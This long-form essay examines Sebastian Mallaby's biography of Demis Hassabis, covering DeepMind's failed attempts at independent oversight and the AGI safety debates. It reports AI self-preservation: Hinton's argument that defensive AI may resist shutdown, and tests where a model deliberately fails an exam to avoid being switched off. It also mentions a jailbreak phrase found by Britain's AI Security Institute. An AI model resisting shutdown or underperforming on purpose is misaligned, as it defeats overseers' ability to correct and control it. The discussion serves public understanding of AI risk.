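# Sebastian Mallaby on Demis Hassabis's Views of AGI Risk and AI Safety

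## Mallaby's book and the view of AGI risk it records

*The Infinity Machine* (March 2026) is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, the British scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and a history of the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Mallaby spent thirteen years at the *Economist* and eight at the *Washington Post*, and is now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. Hassabis believes that AGI could end in catastrophe, yet he has spent most of his working life trying to build it. Mallaby frames the problem as "He wants to do good, but can he be good?" in the Council's *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

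Hassabis grew up in London and at twelve or thirteen was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. He studied computer science at Cambridge, ran a video-game company that failed, took a doctorate in neuroscience, and in 2010 founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Gizmodo. Google bought the company in early 2014 for $658 million. Fortune (2023) reported that in April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with the company's Brain team and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. Hassabis won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company,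 Alphabet. Mallaby's book came out before this change, so it describes Hassabis as still running the lab.

### What the book rests on

Mallaby asked Hassabis for access in late 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* he said that he lost count after thirty hours of interviews with Hassabis and that the total may be nearer thirty-five. Over nearly four years, he also spoke to about a hundred other people inside and outside DeepMind. They include Hassabis's estranged co-founder, his rivals, and academic pioneers of AI who now fear for human survival, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026). Someone inside DeepMind leaked him documents on Project Mario, the company's secret talks with Google about independent governance. Mallaby interviewed people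 who had worked with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but not Altman himself.

Hassabis saw the manuscript before publication, on terms Mallaby first worked out for his biography of the central banker Alan Greenspan. The subject may comment, and the author promises to change nothing. Hassabis disliked the chapter on his long effort to free DeepMind from Google's control, but it stayed in, which is better evidence of the book's independence than the promise itself. On The Progress Network's podcast episode *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?*, Mallaby said that when he checks quotations, his subjects are generally furious and lawyers threaten him. He had to talk to Hassabis's lawyer too, but said Hassabis was "quite reasonable in the end".

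Mallaby's interviews are good evidence of what Hassabis says he believes and, because they ran for years, of whether he kept saying it as circumstances changed. They are much weaker evidence of his motives. Mallaby's pitch for the interviews was that people whose lives AI will disrupt would not accept the technology unless its creator explained himself, so Hassabis had a reason to persuade as well as inform. Mallaby also vouches for Hassabis's character, largely because he behaved decently in the quarrels over the text, but that is little evidence of what he does when safety conflicts with Google's interests. For that, readers have to rely on the leaked documents and the other witnesses. The book's claims about what Altman wanted call for even more caution.

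Reviewers have mostly trusted the book's facts. The LessWrong essay *Book review* judges most of it carefully researched and finds no fault with its grasp of AI, though Mallaby does confuse the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. More seriously, when Mallaby writes that rivalry with China made it almost impossible to restrain the race among American labs, the reviewer could not tell whether this was his own opinion or a report of Hassabis's. The thirty hours Mallaby spent with Hassabis may explain the ambiguity. The Millicosm newsletter's *Book Review* is harsher, and accuses Mallaby of selling a story in which Google is stupid and Hassabis clever. Still, the central claim about Hassabis's outlook does not depend on Mallaby alone, since Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* records a similar mixture of ambition and public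 warning.

### The danger as Hassabis describes it

Hassabis and Legg, DeepMind's two scientific founders, were worried about AI risk before they started the company. Mallaby told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that the two met at a lecture on AI safety. He found that the founders of OpenAI in 2015, and later of Anthropic, also started out fearing that AI could be disastrous, and that each group thought it would be more careful than the last.

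In 2010 the fear of AGI had little scientific basis, since no AI system could yet recognise a picture of a cat. At the Singularity Summits, the gatherings in California where DeepMind found its first big investor, Peter Thiel, believers extrapolated the growth of computing power and estimated that it would match the human brain in roughly the present decade. Hassabis kept some distance from this crowd. When a journalist asked whether he was a "singularitarian", he replied that it felt a bit Californian. But his own forecast is now close to theirs. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he put AGI at about 2030, give or take a year.

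Mallaby sorts the possible catastrophes into two kinds: people may misuse AI, or AI may escape human control and act against people on its own. Misuse could include a cyberattack that freezes a country's infrastructure. Mallaby has sat through war games at RAND, an American research institute, in which an attacker nobody can identify keeps knocking out water and electricity. The division is Mallaby's, but Hassabis's remarks in the book cover both kinds. On misuse, Hassabis asks what would stop bad actors from repurposing a freely available model, and says there is no answer. On control, he allows that it may turn out to be far easier than researchers expected, but insists that nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because a terrorist could misuse an obedient AI, and a lab could lose control of a model even if it kept it away from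 terrorists.

Hassabis will not put a number on the risk from AGI. Explaining to Mallaby why he signed the 2023 extinction statement, he said that nobody knows the percentage or the timescale, only that the risk is "nonzero". A nonzero risk could be tiny, but in the same conversation he said he suspects this one is significant. He thinks things will go well "as long as we have the time to do it properly", and he calls this being a cautious optimist.

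At Stanford, Hassabis said that if he had had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best scientists would criticise one another's ideas and understand each step as they took it. In DeepMind's early years he had hoped for something close to this, a "singleton" scenario in which one careful lab builds AGI without rivals. Under the CERN-like plan, AGI would have come later, perhaps by ten years, but the public would not have had to wait for the benefits, because the scientists could have spun off specialised tools such as AlphaFold along the way.

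Hassabis's nearest estimate of how long the proper way would take is ten years. In the same talk he said that the present competition is perhaps the most ferocious there has ever been, that progress is outpacing understanding, and that leading scientists could not even agree on a short list of the checks AI needs. By his own account, the condition on his optimism does not currently hold. He was optimistic anyway, on the grounds that humanity has always found a way when the pressure is on. In the book he bases his optimism on his decades of living and working with AI. Neither seems to me a very strong reason to think that the missing ten years will not matter.

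### Science before engineering, and what it cost

For Hassabis, doing it properly means doing it as science. In its early work, DeepMind trained its systems on games because a game is self-contained, has a clear score and lets a program fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. When the researchers moved on to proteins, they had the best prediction system in the world within two years, and the head of the team wanted to declare victory. Hassabis refused because beating the other groups was not enough if the predictions were still too rough for designing medicines. He replaced the team's leader and continued until the predictions were good enough.

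He thinks the rest of the industry falls short of this standard. Mallaby reports that several labs, including DeepMind, had something like ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, but held back because their systems made things up. Hassabis resents OpenAI for going ahead. He told Mallaby that the true reason to build AI was to draw closer to whatever intelligence may have designed the universe, and that the moment calls for "reverence and respect". Instead he sees a gold rush, full of people who were talking about cryptocurrency a year earlier. Reverence is not a safety technique, and a chatbot that invents facts is a much smaller problem than one that escapes control, but the habit of finding out what a system does before releasing it to the public is relevant to both.

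The same attitude had a downside. Mallaby writes that academics in AI tended to look down on engineering, and that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist, loved the new lab partly because it revered engineers. Brute force worked extremely well. Researchers found that language models improve fairly predictably as their makers increase computing power, data and model size, a pattern known as scaling laws. The LessWrong *Book review* notes that DeepMind underestimated this pattern around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Hassabis has partly conceded the point, saying at Stanford that the success of transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, at learning language from internet text was probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years.

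It is less clear how far his taste for science is to blame. The Millicosm *Book Review* argues that Hassabis had no interest in language models and spread his lab across weather prediction, theorem-proving and other bets that have not worked out. The review also calls those bets extremely reasonable, because the current way of building AI may not lead to AGI, and points out that DeepMind's own Chinchilla project later demonstrated the value of more data and larger models. So DeepMind's researchers were able to do the work on scaling, but they came to it late.

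The delay lost DeepMind market share and put at risk the time that Hassabis's optimism depends on, because a cautious lab can set the pace only while it is ahead. After consumers took to ChatGPT, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". An earlier push on scaling might have kept DeepMind in front and the pace slower, or it might have started the race sooner. Mallaby doesn't settle which.

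### Hinton's argument and Mallaby's change of mind

Mallaby was not afraid of AI when he began the project. He accepted that machines would become more intelligent than people, and that more intelligent agents usually dominate less intelligent ones. But he thought machines would lack a motive to do so, because evolution had given humans a fierce drive to survive and pass on their DNA, and nothing comparable had shaped a computer program.

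Mallaby gave up this view while arguing with Geoffrey Hinton for two hours in a kitchen in Toronto. Hinton, the computer scientist whose work underlies modern neural networks, has warned publicly that AI may destroy humanity, and Mallaby had hoped to make him admit that he was exaggerating. Hinton granted that AI has not evolved to survive, but said that people would, for their own reasons, give an AI cleverer than they are the same drive to stay alive. For example, a country that has a powerful AI and fears an enemy attack would have to authorise the AI to defend itself, and if necessary to strike back, because a cyberattack moves too fast for a human to respond.

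The early steps of the argument are hard to fault. Defence at machine speed does require delegation, and a country that refuses to delegate may lose to one that does. But when Mallaby retold the argument to Mounk, he said that the owners would have given the AI a sense of pain and fear, which does not follow. An instruction to repel attackers is narrower than a drive to survive at any cost, and a program can carry it out without feeling anything or resisting its owners.

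Hinton's argument does not require the AI to have feelings, however. The AI has to decide who counts as an attacker, and an operator trying to shut it down during a crisis may look like an intruder with a stolen password. Training a system to survive attacks therefore trains it, in effect, to treat a shutdown attempt as a possible attack. Whether it resists a legitimate shutdown depends on how well its designers can make it yield to the right people. This conclusion is weaker than "it now has a survival instinct", but it is still worrying, because the designers would be relying on the AI to tell operators from attackers exactly when they had least time to check its judgment.

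Mallaby is not quite consistent about how much to trust designers. He dismisses the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips kills everyone to get at the metal, arguing that only crude programming would fail to forbid it. But if rules can reliably forbid killing people for metal, they should also be able to forbid resisting a shutdown, and if they can't, he should take the paperclip case more seriously.

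Mallaby also has some evidence from tests, which he described on The Progress Network's podcast. Researchers tell a model that they will switch it off if it passes an exam. The model fails, and its written reasoning shows that it did so deliberately, although nobody had told it to protect itself. These staged tests do not show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use. But they do suggest that self-protection can appear without the cyberwar in Hinton's story, which makes the worry broader than the argument that converted Mallaby.

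Another of Hinton's claims in the book, that there are no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, is false as a universal rule. The LessWrong reviewer gives several counterexamples, including the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which alters the behaviour of mice, and cats that train their owners to feed them. These exceptions are not very reassuring, though. The parasite evolved its hold on mice over a long period, during which mice could not rewrite their own brains as an AI might.

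Mallaby does not record any of this as Hassabis's own reasoning. Hassabis's picture of a good outcome comes partly from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which highly intelligent machines pursue their own intrigues and leave humans to flourish. Mallaby thinks such a future is possible in theory, provided people do not pass on their own egotism and will to survive to the machines. Hinton's scenario describes how they might do so, and it starts with an enemy. A single lab with no rivals would have much less reason to build an AI that fights for its life. This is a further justification for Hassabis's dislike of the race, though he does not offer it in these conversations.

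Mallaby only partly changed his mind. He now says he cannot rule out machines with a will to survive, but he does not wake up worrying about doom, and he calls a 100 percent probability of it ridiculous. He compares estimates of doom to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they bring to it. One of Hinton's former students told him that before Hinton expected AI to finish off humanity, he had expected bioweapons to do so. Mallaby says he sees the case for being very worried, but "temperamentally and emotionally, I just can't get there".

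This psychological explanation is plausible, though it rests mostly on anecdote. It does not show that the gloomy estimates are wrong, since a pessimist can be right about a particular danger. It also applies to optimists. Hassabis refuses to name a percentage, but "it's going to go OK" is also an estimate, and he describes himself as a big believer in human ingenuity.

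## The attempts to put DeepMind under independent oversight

### One lab without rivals

Hassabis's first plan for making AGI safe was the "singleton" scenario of DeepMind's early years. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's account, in which Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on safely creating superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual task). His models were the Manhattan Project, which designed the atomic bomb at a secret site in New Mexico, and *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card's novel about a gifted boy whom the military trains on a space station to fight an alien species. Hassabis identifies strongly with the boy.

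The plan needs a lab without rivals because safety work takes time. A lab that finds something alarming in its system can stop for a year if nobody else is close. If a competitor is three months behind, it will take the lead during the pause and may be less careful, so even a lab that wants to stop has a safety reason to continue.

The plan also needs a lab that deserves to be trusted with so much power, and Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, thought that Google's ownership ruled this out. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that after the purchase Google had perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and practically unlimited money, while its co-founder Larry Page did not care about safety. Musk has since become a competitor, so he has an interest in telling it this way. But he and Sam Altman also considered whether a few AI systems under big corporations would be safer than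 many independent ones. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), they discussed this at the dinner where they decided to start OpenAI, and chose many independent systems because these could keep one another in check. That works only if the systems are similarly powerful and defence is about as easy as attack. Having many labs also makes a pause much harder, since every lab would have to agree to it.

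OpenAI started in late 2015. Mallaby writes that to believers in the single-lab scenario, this was "the Fall", the moment when the serpent entered the garden. But DeepMind already faced competition for researchers. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students had auctioned themselves to the technology companies. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won at $44 million. Facebook then built its own AI lab. A London start-up could never have hired all the elite scientists. OpenAI became the second well-funded group aiming at AGI, and it claimed to be the careful one.

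Hassabis may later have had a chance to recover part of the plan. According to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed around 2019 that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two should then work together. Hassabis preferred to continue alone. By then he had reasons to distrust OpenAI, but his refusal suggests he wanted the single lab to be his own.

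### The safety terms of the sale to Google

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the bidding for talent changed his mind. It is less clear how badly he needed the money. Hodson's 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, *DeepMind and Google*, says that the company had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. The LessWrong reviewer takes from Mallaby's book that funding had become uncomfortably tight and that Hassabis disliked spending time raising more. Both can be true, since a company may have enough cash to operate and still be unable to outbid Google for researchers and computers.

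The founders set two conditions for a sale: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Mallaby told Mounk that Hassabis wanted this board, rather than corporate directors who answer for profits, to have the final say on releasing AI. According to the LessWrong reviewer, Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board. The book raised the reviewer's opinion of Suleyman, but the reviewer doubted that he had the political skill to make such a board effective.

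Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept their conditions. Turning down the larger sum is good evidence that the founders meant what they said about safety, although they also had other reasons to prefer Google. Hassabis thought Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and Google could credibly promise enough computing power.

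Hodson reported that the two companies put the oversight condition into a signed contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up. It gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind might create. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing against its owner. Another said that all three founders sat on the board.

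If the contract was that strong, it is odd that Hassabis spent the following years asking Google for a different arrangement. Its reliance on the word "AGI" was probably a weakness. A board whose authority begins when AGI exists has little to do until then, and somebody has to decide when AGI has arrived. The promise was also easy for Google to make in 2014, when hardly anyone expected AGI soon.

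### The meeting at SpaceX

The board met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a fuller printing of the article by Metz and colleagues, names three Google executives who attended: Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin, and the chairman, Eric Schmidt. DeepMind's founders were there, along with Musk, the investor Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival. Mallaby says Musk chaired.

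The founders said they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned of a flood of disinformation and predicted that people who lost their jobs to AI would blame Google, which would have to share its wealth and help provide a basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. The meeting was about the control of AGI, but the recorded disagreement was over unemployment, which the board had no power to address.

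The board never met again. Mallaby told Mounk that the meeting was a disaster because its chairman had set up OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. That order of events is slightly off, since OpenAI did not launch until late that year, but Musk was probably looking for a counterweight to Google before the meeting. He had already failed to keep Page from getting control of DeepMind, and had fallen out with Page at a party in July. Isaacson places the meeting before Musk's talk with President Obama in May 2015, but the August date given by Metz and colleagues is safer because they spoke to three people familiar with the meeting.

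Hassabis was furious. He had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, Mallaby writes, and they had used what they heard of DeepMind's plans "to double-cross him". Both men put money into OpenAI. According to Isaacson, Musk dismissed the board as a sham. The failure is hard to blame on the idea of outside oversight, because this board was not very independent. Its members included top executives of DeepMind's owner and a former investor who resented the sale, and they would have had trouble overseeing anything together.

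### Project Mario

Four days before the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet, and that ventures less related to its search engine would become separate businesses. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be one of them, with its own governance. Alphabet executives, including the finance chief Ruth Porat, objected that AI was too important to the company's strategy for DeepMind to be separate, and that Google was DeepMind's only customer.

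Mallaby has dated the start of the secret talks both to autumn 2015 and to 2016. In *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, he told Goldsmith that Hassabis fought the "secret battle" of Project Mario between 2016 and 2019 because Google had "kind of reneged" on the terms of the sale. The two dates could both be right if Hassabis saw his chance in the Alphabet reorganisation of 2015 and the sustained bargaining followed in 2016. That would also match the three years of negotiations that Mallaby found in the leaked documents. DeepMind's general counsel did not want him to publish the story of these negotiations.

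DeepMind's main proposal was a nine-member board, now known as the 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. The founders needed a credible threat to leave in order to get it. According to Mallaby, Hoffman gave them one by offering $1 billion to back a walkout, even though Hassabis had accused him of double-crossing him over OpenAI. In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away from Google.

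Hoffman's billion dollars, then worth about £775 million, would have lasted less than three years at the rate DeepMind was losing money. Hodson reports that it lost £282 million in 2017, and the loss would have been larger without the £54 million it billed to other Alphabet companies that year. The staff would also have had to leave their software behind or fight Google for it. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, and by 2019 OpenAI had turned to Microsoft for another billion. That history suggests that if DeepMind had left Google, it might well have ended up with another corporate patron, and would have had to negotiate its safety terms again.

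The threat still had some force, because many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have had them in London than at Facebook. ABS News Service's text recounts that Google responded by raising the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff. A source also told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale. These measures made a walkout more expensive for the founders and staff but did not resolve the question of governance.

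Sundar Pichai, who ran Google from 2015, refused to accept the board. The LessWrong reviewer finds Pichai, as Mallaby portrays him, rather short-sighted about AI around 2017, and thinks Google's founders understood its future better but were no longer active enough to matter. Hodson described Page as DeepMind's sympathiser at the highest level. Musk considered Page the main danger, but Page's belief in AI made him patient with DeepMind, whatever he thought of the risks. In December 2019, Pichai also succeeded Page as head of Alphabet.

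Mallaby says that the effort faded after 2019, but formal talks seem to have continued until April 2021, seven years after the sale. Google ended them that month, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an account of Parmy Olson's reporting for the *Wall Street Journal*. A review board of Google executives, the people whom the founders had wanted outsiders to check, was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

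### What the 3-3-3 board could have done

The nine-member board would decide by simple majority, so a decision would need five votes. If DeepMind's three members voted one way and Alphabet's three the other, the side backed by at least two of the three independents would win. Alphabet would own all of DeepMind and fund it, but DeepMind's members could overrule Alphabet with the support of two independents.

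The independents would have been powerless, however, whenever DeepMind and Alphabet agreed, because the two companies would have had six votes to the independents' three. The board would have protected DeepMind from Alphabet better than it protected the public from both of them. DeepMind's board members would also have been Alphabet employees, with salaries and shares that depended on its success. If one of them had sided with Alphabet, it would have had four votes and needed only one independent for a majority. Requiring the consent of two independents before any system was released would have fixed these weaknesses, but it would also have given outsiders a veto over both companies.

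The board might have forbidden a release, but it could not have made Alphabet provide money or computers for the next experiment. If Alphabet had kept losing votes, it could have cut DeepMind's budget and moved the work to Google Brain, its other AI lab, where the board would have had no authority. That would have been slow and expensive, and many researchers might have quit, so the board would have had some power, though more to delay and embarrass Alphabet than to control it.

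Mallaby argues that the attempts failed because a for-profit company could not give outsiders a say over its proprietary technology. He is partly right, because Alphabet would have lost majority control of a technology that its executives considered strategic. But "could not" is too strong, because Google had signed the Review Agreement, which on Hodson's account gave a panel control of the most valuable thing DeepMind might ever make. OpenAI's investors also put billions into a company that sat under a non-profit board. When that board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, investors and employees forced it to back down within five days. It seems that companies will accept outside control on paper as long as any sacrifice it might require is far off. By the time of Project Mario, AGI looked closer and more valuable, and DeepMind was asking for a board that could outvote its owner.

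The profit motive may not be the whole explanation either, because people who are confident of their good intentions tend to think others need oversight more than they do. In 2016 Suleyman set up a panel of outsiders to review DeepMind's health-care division, which handled patients' records. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he feared that the panel was window-dressing. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended the panel as unusually radical because its members could speak freely in public. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. So Suleyman, the founder who pushed hardest for outsiders to restrain Google,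 was apparently unwilling to give them much power over his own project.

### A seat at the table

After Project Mario, Hassabis stopped asking for a structure that could overrule Google and relied on his own influence inside it. Mallaby told Goldsmith that Hassabis reasons he has "a seat at the table" if he commits to Google, works as part of the team and understands the pressures on a corporation. Hassabis expects that when a hard decision comes, he can speak up for safety and his colleagues will listen.

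He has some reason to think this works better than a board. The formal body he won in 2014 met once, and the one he spent years designing never met. Outside directors see what managers choose to show them a few times a year, while the head of a lab learns early what a new system can do and can change the research before there is anything to vote on. The 2023 merger also made Hassabis much more powerful by putting him in charge of Google Brain, the lab to which Alphabet might have moved work that a DeepMind board had blocked.

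But an insider keeps his influence only while he is useful to the company, so he has to choose his fights. Each time he gives way, he can tell himself that he is saving his influence for something more important, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether he is doing this or has given up. Under the 3-3-3 plan, Alphabet would at least have had to face a vote, which would have left a record. When Google overrules an adviser in private, there is no such record unless he resigns or someone leaks the documents.

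The protection also lasts only as long as the person takes part in decisions. Hassabis still does after changing jobs in August 2026, and his new post at Alphabet may even bring him closer to its leadership. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) identified as the lab's chief technology officer, now runs it from day to day, and he never promised an ethics board.

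## The pause letter, the extinction statement and international coordination

Influence inside Google could at best restrain Google. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, signed it. Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, refused to sign.

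### Why Hassabis would not sign

Hassabis told Mallaby that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help", because a pause needs the whole world to take part, including China. Only the signatories would have stopped, and nobody would have monitored the pause. He also thought a pause could make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving during it. He asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium, after which a programming prodigy in his parents' garage would own a home computer as powerful as a data centre. The world would then depend on "random actors" rather than on a few leading labs whose heads all know one another.

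The letter anticipated the first two problems. It called for a verifiable pause that included all the key labs, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. But it did not explain how anyone would check compliance or bring in China, so Hassabis was right to doubt that a pause would work. His refusal also made the pause less likely to work, since he ran one of the few labs that could have trained the systems it covered.

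His argument about chips is a poor answer to this letter, because it assumes a pause of ten years and the letter asked for six months. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $84 million after six months, and hardly anyone new could afford it. After ten years it would cost about $3 million, which is still far more than the price of a home computer, but thousands of companies and some criminal groups could afford it.

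The argument also assumes that governments would leave computing power alone for the whole ten years. They had already begun to regulate it in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Mallaby pointed out to Goldsmith that most large clusters of AI chips are in the United States, and that chipmakers depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Governments strong enough to halt training for a decade could probably also license the best chips and limit the size of clusters. This would be much more intrusive than what the letter's signatories wanted, because science and business use the same chips. The limit would also have to keep falling as programmers learned to train the same model with less hardware. So Hassabis has a good argument against a long halt that covers only training, but not against halts in general.

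The argument is awkward for him in any case, because chips would also have improved during the extra ten years that his CERN-like plan allowed. He could say that the scientists would have spent that time learning to make AGI safe, but the letter's drafters wanted the labs to use the six-month pause for the same purpose.

Mallaby writes that Hassabis "had a point" and that a pause by itself would not achieve much. He finds indirect support in Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, and who did not sign the letter either. Yudkowsky also thought the proposal too weak, but he concluded that governments should ban frontier development, shut down the big computing clusters, and be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country refused to join. He also proposed a limit on the computing power anyone could use for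 training, to be lowered as algorithms improved. These measures would close the gap that Hassabis had found.

Mallaby thinks someone so sure of doom can justify any measure, even one that risks nuclear war. He told Mounk that people who argue for radical government action tend to exaggerate the problem and play down how hard the policy would be. That is a fair criticism of the airstrikes, but it applies less to a ceiling on computing power, which could be worth having even if the chance of disaster were 5 percent.

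### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity in San Francisco, published a statement that Hassabis did sign. The one-sentence statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Mallaby counts some 350 notable signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the other major labs, and writes that only Meta and the "open-weight partisans" were absent. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, are indeed missing from the CAIS list. But at least one supporter of open models signed. Emad Mostaque is on the list, and he then ran Stability AI, which had given away the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, the year before.

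Hassabis signed the extinction statement, though he would have liked an extra sentence about how much good AI could do. He wanted credible people to contradict the idea, which he associated with LeCun, that there was no risk at all. As Hassabis reports LeCun's view, there must be a safe way to build AI, and therefore engineers will build it that way. Hassabis replies that nobody yet knows the safe way, and that even if LeCun built his own system correctly, nothing would stop "half the world building it the wrong way".

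This last point holds however good LeCun's design turns out to be. Defense can be slower than attack, as when a virus spreads around the world in weeks but a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. A defender of LeCun therefore can't count on many AI systems keeping one another in check, which was Musk and Altman's reason for founding OpenAI. The point also applies to DeepMind, because its own care does not make its rivals careful. On his own reasoning, Hassabis needs rules that bind the other labs, because building AGI well himself is not enough to make it safe.

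Hassabis thinks the statement did what its signatories wanted. If somebody said that LeCun saw no need for a debate about safety, others could now reply that Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis did. That was a modest aim, and signing required no sacrifice from DeepMind. Hassabis's objections to the pause letter were serious, but they also suited his employer, because a pause would have interrupted work on Gemini, the model with which Google hoped to catch up with OpenAI and which it was training by May 2023.

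### Bletchley Park and a CERN for AI

Hassabis told Mallaby that the conversation about safety had to include governments. In 2023 he privately suggested to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that Britain hold an international discussion on AI safety and invite everyone, including the Chinese. Mallaby told Goldsmith that he learned this from Sunak's advisers, and that Hassabis never mentioned it. That makes the story more credible, though it does not prove that the idea was Hassabis's alone. Sunak met Hassabis, Altman and Amodei together in Downing Street that May, and any of them could have encouraged him.

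Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They set no limits on those models, but they backed an international scientific report on AI risk, which Bengio led, and agreed to meet again. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts moved the emphasis from safety towards investment, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration.

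The most useful result was probably the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which Sunak launched around the time of the summit to test advanced models for the British government. Mallaby told Mounk that its researchers once found a phrase that could unlock forbidden behaviour in any of the leading language models, and that the labs fixed the flaw when the institute told them. The summit's declaration did not require labs to fix such flaws.

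Hassabis's larger idea, a CERN for AI, remains a proposal. Mallaby described it to Mounk as a multilateral governing body that would set policies and either enforce them or leave that to national governments. The name is confusing because CERN runs particle accelerators and does not regulate anyone. In early 2025 Hassabis himself proposed a CERN for joint research on AGI, a separate counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to watch for unsafe projects, and something like a technical United Nations over both. A joint laboratory would end the race only if the existing companies joined it or stopped, and the other two bodies would have to make them do so.

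### From testing to slowing down

By the summer of 2026 Hassabis had a more modest plan, which one country could start alone. At a talk in June he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the labs and asked for regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The following month, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that the United States create a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models counted as "frontier". Labs would at first volunteer these models for testing up to thirty days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Once the tests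 had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and other lab heads, and he hoped his proposed AI watchdog would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The labs had a new reason to want settled rules, because in June the administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure.

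The plan does less about what happens before a release. Hassabis warns in it about AI systems that improve themselves, but a lab could use such a system internally for months before submitting it for testing, and might lose control of it in that time. The definition of a frontier model is also a problem, because models below the threshold would be exempt and the body would keep updating the threshold as AI improved. Hassabis told Axios that within eighteen months, open models that no government controls could have today's hacking abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. If the threshold rises along with the best systems, a model dangerous enough to worry him now could later be exempt from testing, and a prodigy in a garage could download it.

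On 12 September 2026 Hassabis expressed support for measures beyond testing. Amodei had published an essay that morning arguing that the labs needed to pace their development of new models, and Musk and Altman quickly agreed. That evening Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed working through, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

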